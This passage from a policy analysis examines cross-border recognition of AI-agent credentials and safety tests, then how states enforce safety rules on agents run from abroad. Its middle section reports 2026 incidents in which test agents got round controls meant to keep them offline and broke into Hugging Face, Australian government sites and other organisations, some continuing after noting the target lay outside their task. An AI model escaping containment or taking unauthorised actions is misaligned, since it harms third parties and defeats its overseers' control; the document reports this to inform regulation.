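The country where an agent acts would have to recognise foreign credentials and tests, while the country where the people behind it and the money are would have to recognise foreign trace requests and judgments. If Japan accepts a bad credential, a Japanese shop may lose money, but if Singapore acts on a bad trace request, it exposes one of its own residents to a foreign government. Countries will therefore probably agree on credentials and tests before they agree on traces. Judgments already have recognition rules and treaties.

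### When a foreign credential is good enough

A foreign credential can be equivalent to a domestic one even if the issuer checked the person differently, as long as the check ties the person to the credential just as reliably. The UN's trade law commission based a 2022 model law on this idea and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2023).

Suppose Japan enacted the model law, and Anna's agent offered her old camera to a Japanese second-hand dealer, which must identify the people it buys from. Anna's German credential could satisfy that duty in three ways:

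1. *Approval in advance.* A Japanese authority has already found the German system equivalent, so a court presumes that it is.
2. *Comparison.* Without such a finding, the court compares how much assurance the two systems give. If the countries use identical levels, the German credential must reach at least an equivalent one. If the levels differ, it must be "substantially equivalent" or higher.
3. *Proof afterwards.* The method counts as reliable if evidence shows that it did in fact identify Anna.

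The court can consider technical standards, audits and the purpose of the check, but it may not count the issuer's location against the credential. But if Japanese law prescribes a particular procedure for identifying sellers, the model law does not override that procedure.

The guide says that advance approval gives more certainty but needs an institution to run it, which can be complex and expensive. It therefore suggests reserving approval for services used in higher-value transactions. That advice suits agents badly because a shop's software has to accept or reject an agent within a second. A person selling a camera can wait for the dealer to ask a lawyer, but a court's later finding that an agent's credential was reliable comes too late for the shop. Even small purchases by agents would therefore need a list of approved issuers.

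The model law also defines identity as something a person or company has, so a country that enacted it would recognise Anna but not her agent. It would help more with her instructions, because it also covers electronic signatures. If Anna signed a mandate limiting her agent to €500, a Japanese court could give her signature the same effect as a Japanese one. It is less clear whether the agent's own signature could count as hers, because a signature has to show the person's intention about the signed text, and Anna may never have seen that text.

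A shop that relies on a bad credential would gain the right to sue the issuer for losses caused by a breach of the issuer's duties, such as failing to check who was applying. The issuer can limit this liability by making clear for which purposes or amounts the credential is valid. The shop could not use this rule to recover losses caused by an agent that misbehaves under a properly issued credential.

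An issuer can revoke one person's credential, and after a serious security breach it must contain the damage, if necessary by revoking all affected credentials. But the model law's articles contain no procedure for a country to withdraw its approval of a foreign system. Legislators would have to add one and decide what happens to orders that agents placed before the withdrawal.

Experts also disagree about how to define the levels that courts would compare. In comments that UNCITRAL circulated in 2022, the bankers' association BAFT objected that the draft did not explain how to develop them. The EU and the American standards agency NIST both use three levels but define them differently.

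No state appears to have enacted the identity law. The column for it in UNCITRAL's overview of 1 September 2026 is empty. UNCITRAL says its 1996 model law on electronic commerce has influenced legislation in 88 states, but that law has had 30 years to spread. The identity law may spread through other texts. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth wrote its own model law partly to help members adopt the newer UN texts. One section of the Commonwealth law merges the UN's reliability tests for identity services and for electronic trade documents, according to the journal CILJ.

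### How the EU recognises foreign providers

The EU requires more than equivalent assurance. Under Article 14 of its eIDAS regulation, foreign trust services, such as companies that issue electronic signatures, get the same legal status as the EU's highest-grade ("qualified") services only under an agreement with their country or a formal decision by the European Commission. The foreign providers must meet the requirements that apply to European ones, as a presentation hosted by the CA/Browser Forum explains.

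Since the 2024 revision of the EU's eIDAS regulation, trust services have included signed attestations of a person's attributes, so Article 14 could in principle cover a foreign record of what an agent may do on its owner's behalf. The article does not cover foreign identity schemes such as Singapore's Singpass.

Ukraine's experience suggests that the process can take years. According to a presentation published by the European Commission, Ukraine adopted a law based on eIDAS in 2017, checked its system against an Article 14 checklist in 2020, and passed a law to complete the alignment at the end of 2022. After also publishing a new list of trusted providers, it became the first non-EU country on a Commission list that lets European software validate foreign signatures. That list covers "advanced" signatures, a grade below "qualified", so the listing did not amount to full equivalence. Few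 countries that don't hope to join the EU would rewrite their laws for this level of recognition.

Private companies recognise foreign credentials much faster than governments do. When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate from an issuer that may be in any country. Browser makers decide which issuers to trust, based largely on independent audits. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within weeks. This required no treaty, because a few companies could update the software that most people used.

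Agents' credentials could work in the same way if a few private companies, such as card networks, supplied the software that checks them. Recognition would then be quick to give or withdraw, but those companies would decide which countries' issuers their customers could use.

### Accepting another country's safety test

A credential can stay accurate for years, but a safety test covers only one version of an agent. If the Singapore company changes the model or adds a payment tool, last month's finding that the agent asks before buying may no longer hold. An agreement on tests would therefore have to specify which version the laboratory tested, with which tools, and which changes would invalidate the certificate.

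Trading partners already accept each other's tests of ordinary products. Under a protocol to CETA, the EU–Canada trade agreement, a European laboratory can certify that a product meets Canadian rules, and a Canadian laboratory can do the same for European rules. Each side keeps its own rules and trusts the other's laboratories to test against them. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade goes further. It says members should give "positive consideration" to accepting a foreign rule as equivalent to their own, but lets each member judge whether that rule achieves the same aims.

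The EU's AI Act allows for the first kind of recognition. Assessment bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU can certify high-risk AI systems for the European market, if the bodies meet the standards for European ones or equivalent standards. A shopping agent would probably not count as high-risk, so this would not help the Singapore company.

Such agreements have had mixed results. In 1998 the EU and the United States signed one that covered products from medicines to electrical equipment. The EU later suspended the part on electrical safety because the American workplace safety regulator would not accept the laboratories that European governments had chosen. The part on medicines worked, but only after the American drug regulator had assessed each EU country's inspectorate, a task it finished in 2019.

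The closest precedent for AI may be the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. About 30 countries take part, including Japan, Singapore, Canada and the United States, but not China. Certifying countries audit each other's certification bodies. Since 2014, members have had to accept each other's certificates mainly for the less demanding evaluations. Governments that trust each other on security still want to do the most demanding tests themselves, and they would probably want to do the same for capable agents.

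Differences in national law also limit the value of a foreign test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists, among the differences that matter for harmonising rules, who must evaluate a model and whether the result has consequences. If a test is voluntary and has no failing result, its certificate is of little use to a foreign regulator deciding whether to allow a product. But a jurisdiction can fix this later. For example, Dubai's international financial centre added a certification scheme in 2026 to its 2023 prohibitions.

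Government bodies that test advanced AI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the network's members have tested models together, and a UK account of their July 2025 exercise dealt with agents. In February 2026 the network published areas of consensus on how to run automated evaluations.

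This work makes results easier to compare, which countries need before they can accept each other's tests. But no member appears to have committed to using another's result in place of its own. There is also little to accept yet, because institutes such as Britain's evaluate models and advise on them but do not issue certificates that allow a product to be sold.

The World Internet Conference report, led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, rated 24 countries on public evidence up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. The researchers scored these three together, so the share for certificates alone could differ. More than half had stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods.

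The ratings also suggest that withdrawing recognition will be hard. Only six of the 24 countries had stable systems for reporting AI incidents, and only seven had stable systems for notifying other countries of risks. If an agent certified in Singapore started placing unauthorised orders in Canada, Japan might keep accepting the certificate because nobody had notified it of the problem.

### Certifying whole countries

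*International governance of civilian AI*, a 2023 report by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would check countries instead of companies, certifying whether each country supervises its AI industry to an agreed standard. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from countries that fail certification. They could also stop exporting AI inputs, such as advanced chips, to those countries.

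Air travel has a similar system. The US aviation authority rates whether other countries supervise their airlines properly. It downgraded Mexico in 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until it restored the rating in 2023. The airlines had not necessarily done anything wrong, but they had a strong reason to press their government to fix the problem.

Certification would directly address lax registries for agents. If the Marshall Islands failed certification, Japan could forbid card networks and cloud providers to serve agent companies registered there. The import ban looks much harder to apply. AI now contributes to the design, marketing or accounting of so many products that customs officers could not tell which ones to stop. Restrictions on chips are easier to enforce because chips are physical goods and few companies make the best ones.

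The proposal also depends on an organisation willing to fail powerful members. The Financial Action Task Force, whose grey list works in a similar way, has never listed the United States, although in 2016 its own assessors gave the country their lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies. An AI organisation that never failed the United States or China would in effect exempt the countries whose companies build most of the leading models. It could still put pressure on small countries whose weak rules attract agent companies.

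### Will the agent economy split?

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* predicts that the agent economy will split because states with strong courts have a duty to refuse trace requests from states without them, unless the requests meet the receiving state's standards of due process. That duty is partly a claim about what states ought to do, and in practice they often cooperate case by case. The United States has had a legal assistance treaty with China since 2001. In October 2025, more than 60 states, including China, and the EU signed a UN convention on cybercrime that provides for sharing electronic evidence. Both agreements allow refusals, so requests made under them fall within the paper's exception, since the receiving state can apply its own standards before it answers. The agent economy need not split if that exception is easy to meet, but the exception may do little to help someone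 harmed by an agent if each answer takes ten months, as American answers did on average in 2013.

Even if states do refuse, people will often deal with agents they cannot trace, which makes a complete split less likely. The Japanese shop ships the camera because the card payment went through, whether or not Japanese police could get Anna's name. Tracing matters more when an agent damages a stranger's property or breaks the law. Even then, a business can ask for a deposit, insurance or a local subsidiary that it can sue. Companies are also easier to trace than individuals because public registers list many of them. The likelier outcome is a partial split, in which companies' agents trade fairly freely and anonymous individuals' agents are shut out of many services.

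Countries may not divide by the strength of their courts either. The EU and the United States both have strong courts, yet the EU's Court of Justice has struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to America. Security rivalry and competing technical standards could also divide the market, however strong a country's courts are.

The builders of the Chinese system say that the pattern of future recognition agreements will confirm or refute their prediction. A fair test would require someone to classify countries' courts in advance using an independent measure, because the builders decline to classify China's. The prediction would then be strongly undermined if states with strong courts agreed to carry out traces routinely for states with weak ones, without reviewing them, or if traceable agents traded heavily between the two groups. The absence of an agreement between China and the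 United States would prove little, because their rivalry already explains it. The informative cases are pairs of countries for which politics and the strength of their courts suggest different outcomes, such as Singapore and China, or the United States and an ally whose courts are weak.

### Which countries might agree

The EU and Canada have the clearest plan. At their summit in June 2025, leaders called for digital identities and credentials that work on both sides, and agreed to work on a digital trade agreement. An EU-funded report that July, Jansa and Shamah (2025), in *Study on EU-Canada Digital Identity and Trust Services Interoperability*, used UNCITRAL's model law as a common yardstick for both systems. It made five recommendations:

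1. Start with practical uses that show the benefits, drawing on the EU's large pilot projects.
2. Negotiate an agreement, based on the model law, that gives each side's identity systems and trust services legal effect on the other.
3. Designate the systems and services that qualify.
4. Agree which assurance levels match.
5. Conclude a new equivalence agreement and extend CETA's protocol on product testing.

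The main obstacle is Canada's structure. EU law sets one framework for all member states, while Canada's ten provinces and three territories run their own systems under a national framework that allows more variation. Jansa and Shamah expect technical compatibility first and mutual recognition in the longer term. The partnership behind the plan creates no legal obligations, and there appears to be no recognition agreement yet. Agreement on signatures and company credentials within a few years seems plausible, but agents would come later. Jansa and Shamah mention agents only in passing, as online actors that may have no real-world counterpart, and Europe's wallets do not cover them.

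An agreement between the EU and the United States on credentials is less likely. The two sides published a comparison of their identity terms and assurance levels in 2023. But under Article 14 the foreign country should supervise providers and publish a list of the trusted ones, and the American government has no body that does this for private issuers. American states could issue credentials for people, but the EU would have to assess dozens of issuers. Card networks and browser makers will probably handle most recognition between Europe and America, under contracts instead of treaties.

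Singapore has experience making such agreements. It has agreed with Finland, Germany and South Korea to recognise each other's cybersecurity labels for consumer devices such as smart home products, and has signed memoranda on digital identity with Australia and the UK. Its digital economy agreements refer to UNCITRAL's texts, as CILJ points out. A shared safety label for agents would be a natural next step, but Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary, so it would first have to create a label or credential for others to recognise.

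China could offer its partners a working credential, and it has been building organisations that might adopt one. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its aims include safe AI development, but this does not commit members to accept each other's credentials. Countries in Southeast Asia may adopt China's format for agent identity codes sooner, because reading a code requires much less trust than answering a trace request.

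Western countries could accept a Chinese credential for limited purposes. According to UNCITRAL's guide, identification does not always require a name, so a law could let shops, but not banks, rely on the credential alone. Western governments are unlikely to promise to carry out traces in return.

Singapore's dealings with China will be more informative. In 2021 China applied to join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore founded with Chile and New Zealand. Its members, which now include South Korea, commit to working towards compatible digital identity systems. If they admitted China, countries with strong courts could come to recognise the credentials of Chinese AI agents without agreeing to answer Chinese requests to trace agents.

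## Enforcing safety requirements on agents run from abroad

Recognition agreements help companies that want to prove to a foreign country that their agents are safe. Safety laws must also deal with unplanned damage and with operators who are unwilling to answer questions. In the summer of 2026, two American developers, one of them OpenAI, disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. Australian government websites were among the targets of OpenAI's agents, and regulators have been looking for laws that apply ever since.

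### What the agents did

OpenAI ran several of its models with fewer safeguards than usual to measure how well they could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The test was very hard, so they looked for answers elsewhere. In July, without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and took a limited amount of private data. Some agents noted in their recorded reasoning that the target was outside their task but carried on, while others declined to take part.

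Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI dates its discovery to a security alert on 19 July and says it then told Hugging Face. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), California's lawsuit alleges that Hugging Face told OpenAI instead. The order matters because reporting deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident.

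OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* explains that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed led to these intrusions, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. The earliest dated from April, and the news site The State of AI reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed. A country that relied on victims to report such intrusions would have missed those two.

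OpenAI's models entered Australian government websites in June, including a Medicare statistics portal. The company discovered this in August but told Australia only in September, through a general email address (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it handled the incident.

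### Lawsuits and subpoenas in the United States

American officials started with consumer protection law. In August a coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, demanded that OpenAI stop the tests until it could run them safely (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August Alabama subpoenaed the company's records as part of an investigation into a possible breach of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Alabama would have to connect the intrusion to its own consumers, which may be difficult because the model that did most of the damage was never on sale to them.

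On 29 September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access and is not seeking damages. Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST has to show that the attack harmed LASST itself. It argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

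LASST's harder task may be to prove knowledge, because the anti-hacking law covers people who *knowingly* enter a computer without permission. California's AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own, but does not establish that anyone acted knowingly. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access knowingly or in "willful blindness", and points out that the company disabled safeguards and set tasks the agents could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* probably won't help OpenAI, because these agents had no outside user who could count as the one entering the computers.

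OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. LASST could use this to show that the company was able to prevent the attack, but failing to prevent an attack is closer to carelessness than to knowledge.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that it created a public nuisance and misled the public about its testing. He wants the court to make the company change its practices, give up its profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation. These claims depend on whether OpenAI knew that its testing was dangerous, so Bonta does not have to prove that anyone knew of the attack while it was happening.

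Bonta's complaint also covers events abroad. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, and the complaint lists cases involving a German website and the Australian government. A court order would bind the company in the state where it is headquartered, so the German site could benefit without suing, though any penalties would stay in California.

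OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge every major lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also cited the detailed reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and its offer to work with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards. Anthropic's disclosure supports his point that other labs share the problem, but that is not a defence to a nuisance claim.

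Bonta also has leverage that no foreign regulator has. His 2025 approval of OpenAI's restructuring came with a binding agreement that includes security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers an escape from a test

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These rules cover risks such as loss of control and cyber offence. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act.

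On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Its requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), Bloomberg reported in early December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, but the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

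Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can do so once an escaped model affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both arguments and the Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

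The comparison is a weak argument that the Act already covers escapes, though it is a good reason to pass a law that does. The exemption ends when a company supplies a model to the market, and breaking into a customer's server is not supplying it. The Act also withdraws the exemption for testing in real-world conditions, but it defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape doesn't seem to fit that definition.

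The Commission has a better argument for models already on sale. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from the models' development as well as their use. GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's incidents. If those models were on sale in the EU at the time, the Commission could ask whether their developers had assessed the danger of testing them this way. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

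OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for what happened between April and July 2026. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or impose fines until August 2026, as Tech Policy Press's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains.

### Which foreign companies the safety laws reach

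A company outside the EU comes under the AI Act if it puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act therefore covers the Singapore company, which sells its shopping agent to Germans, and the American developer if it offers its model in the EU. It also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. That rule fits a Canadian firm that sends AI-written credit reports to a French bank, but not an agent that someone in Brazil uses to break into the Munich clinic. The Act's preamble refers to output intended for use in the EU, and the clinic is the target of the attack rather than a user of the agent's output.

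A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking its duties, it must resign and tell the office why. Developers of open models need no representative unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. But a company that ignores other European laws, as Clearview AI has, can also ignore the requirement to appoint a representative.

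The Commission can demand documents, test a model and order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stricter duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

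California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover far fewer companies. They apply to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their main duties, which include publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 does not limit its definition of a developer to companies based in California, and New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A large Chinese developer could fall under both, although an American court would still need jurisdiction over it. The Singapore company falls under neither, because it did not train the model.

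The penalties also differ. California can impose up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the EU's 3% penalty would be $15 million.

### How fast companies have to report

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | State emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
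| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The large developer | State authorities | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | The developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay; a voluntary EU code sets 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the leaked personal data | Data protection regulator | 72 hours |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | The organisation under attack, if it is in a covered sector | National cybersecurity authority | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report |

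The last two rules have some of the shortest deadlines, but they apply to the organisation whose systems were broken into, and two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case did not know this had happened. The developer was better placed to find out, but its duties depend on what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, an incident mostly means death, injury or a catastrophe. It can also mean that a model deceived its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report it in California.

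None of these deadlines required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. A developer reports to the authority whose law requires it, and that authority doesn't have to tell the country where the agent acted. If OpenAI had been required to report to Australia within 72 hours of its discovery in August, Australia would have known by early September at the latest.

Reports also come too late to stop an attack in progress. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to California, so it could have ended before even a 72-hour deadline expired. Under OpenAI's new internal rule for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

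### When nobody knows whose agent it is

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own agents, kept records and came forward. Safety duties are much harder to enforce when the developer, the deployer and the user are different people in different countries, or when one of them is hiding.

Reporting is affected first, because a developer cannot report an incident if it does not know its model caused it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials, so the platform's account records would have identified the wrong users. If the Singapore company's agent had done this, the American developer might have seen only heavy use by one customer. The developer and the deployer could also each believe that the other had to report the incident.

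Conflicting liability rules make companies more reluctant to admit incidents. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control is now part of California's case against it. A developer that reports an incident in Brussels may wonder whether a plaintiff in Tokyo or San Francisco will obtain the report, and its lawyers will probably advise it to define incidents narrowly. Legislators could protect reports from use in private lawsuits, as aviation safety schemes often do, but that protection would not bind courts in other countries.

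Only someone who controls the server, the model or the credentials can stop an agent. When OpenAI found out what its agents were doing, it could halt the tests itself. A Japanese regulator trying to stop the shopping agent would have to ask the Singapore company, the developer or the host. Each may hesitate, because a company that cuts off a customer at a foreign regulator's request could be liable for breach of contract if the regulator is wrong. A law protecting companies that act on such requests in good faith would help, but only if that law governs the contract.

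To recall an agent, a company needs to know which version is faulty and, if customers run their own copies, who has it. If the agent runs on its maker's servers, the maker can easily fix it with one update. If customers run their own copies, a recall notice reaches only the customers whose addresses the maker has. The developer and the deployer may each resist a recall because agreeing to one could look like an admission of fault in a later lawsuit. An EU recall order covers only the EU market, so the same version may stay on sale in Singapore and keep sending requests to European websites.

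Auditors depend on records that companies would rather keep private. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of messages, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI has been more open with outside researchers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident and published a report. But OpenAI chose to give them access, and a foreign auditor cannot rely on a company doing so. In Anthropic's case, the records were also split between the developer and the company that supplied the test environment. If those two were in different countries, an auditor might need legal authority in both.

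### Where a state can act without the operator

If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to an operator who stayed silent in a country that refused to help, a victim's government could still have put pressure on companies and property within its reach. The ranking below puts first the measures that can stop an agent itself without identifying its operator.

| Rank | Point of control | What the state can do | How the operator can escape |
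|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hosts, and developers that run models for customers | Order them to cut off the server or account | Move to a host abroad, or run its own model |
| 2 | Payment firms | Stop fees from customers | Take stablecoins, or have no customers |
| 3 | Local assets | Seize money and property | Keep nothing in the country |
| 4 | Platforms the agent visits | Make them refuse agents without credentials | Pose as a human visitor |
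| 5 | App stores | Have the app removed | Offer the agent on a website |

The hosting company is the first place to turn because the network address in the victim's log usually identifies it, even when nothing identifies the operator. A few large companies, most of them American, run much of the world's rented computing power and have offices in many countries. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, but there appears to be no final rule. Such checks would help identify the operator as well as shut down the agent. An order to a host does not work if the host, like the operator, is in a country that refuses to help.

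Payment firms can be more effective against a business, which needs income every month, but they do little against an operator who wants to cause damage. They may also act on informal pressure, which is open to abuse. In 2015 a sheriff in Illinois got Visa and Mastercard to stop serving the classified-ads site Backpage, and a federal appeals court held that his threats violated the First Amendment. A state that wants card networks to cut off an agent company should therefore have a law specifying when they must do so.

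Seizing assets can compensate victims even when the operator will never cooperate, but it seldom stops an agent. In November the FBI announced that the United States had seized $1.2 billion of the cryptocurrency that hackers took from the exchange Binance. The FBI blames North Korea for the theft.

Platforms are the easiest to reach because many are local companies, but they rank low. Japan could order its large shops to turn away agents without credentials, but the shops would have to recognise agents that pose as customers, and they would lose honest foreign buyers whose countries issue no credentials. App stores come last because agents that attack servers do not need them, though they matter for consumer products. When India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, Apple and Google removed the apps from their Indian stores.

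### Models that anyone can download

Most of these measures are weaker if the operator runs a downloaded model on its own machines, because the developer cannot suspend or update it against the operator's wishes. OpenAI expects open models to soon be about as capable as its July agents.

Italy's action against the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows that restricting an AI service does not stop people from running a downloaded model. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked what DeepSeek's chatbot did with users' data. The companies behind it answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's models and run them without the company's involvement.

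The AI Act can require the developer of a powerful open model to assess its risks before release, and the Commission can order the developer to withdraw it. Sites such as Hugging Face can then delete the files, but they cannot retrieve the copies people already have. A state therefore has its best chance to influence the developer before release, and only if the developer has something to lose there.

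After an open model is released, restricting access to computing power is the strongest remaining way to control it. The most capable open models need servers with several expensive chips, so many operators have to rent them, and a host can shut down a downloaded model as easily as any other program. A host cannot stop someone who owns the chips or runs a smaller model on a home computer. In those cases, a state can only improve the defences of likely targets and look for the person responsible, as it would with any hacker.

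### Agents that a state runs or tolerates

If a government is behind the agent, the victim's own government can complain under the law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in articles in 2001. A state is responsible for its own agencies even when they exceed their instructions, so a security service could not excuse an attack on the Munich clinic by arguing that its agent went further than ordered. A state is also responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but the International Court of Justice interprets this narrowly. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court held that it was not responsible for particular abuses they committed because there was no proof that it had effective control of those operations. By that standard, paying a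 company that runs hacking agents would not by itself make a government responsible for each attack.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Governments disagree about whether this rule is binding for cyberattacks. Even if it is, the United States is not responsible for the intrusion into Australia's websites merely because OpenAI is American. Australia would have to show that American officials knew about the agents' activity and failed to take reasonable steps against it, and OpenAI says it found out only in August. When a state is responsible, the injured state may take proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation it owes that state. The clinic would probably recover nothing in court, because foreign states are generally immune from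 such claims.
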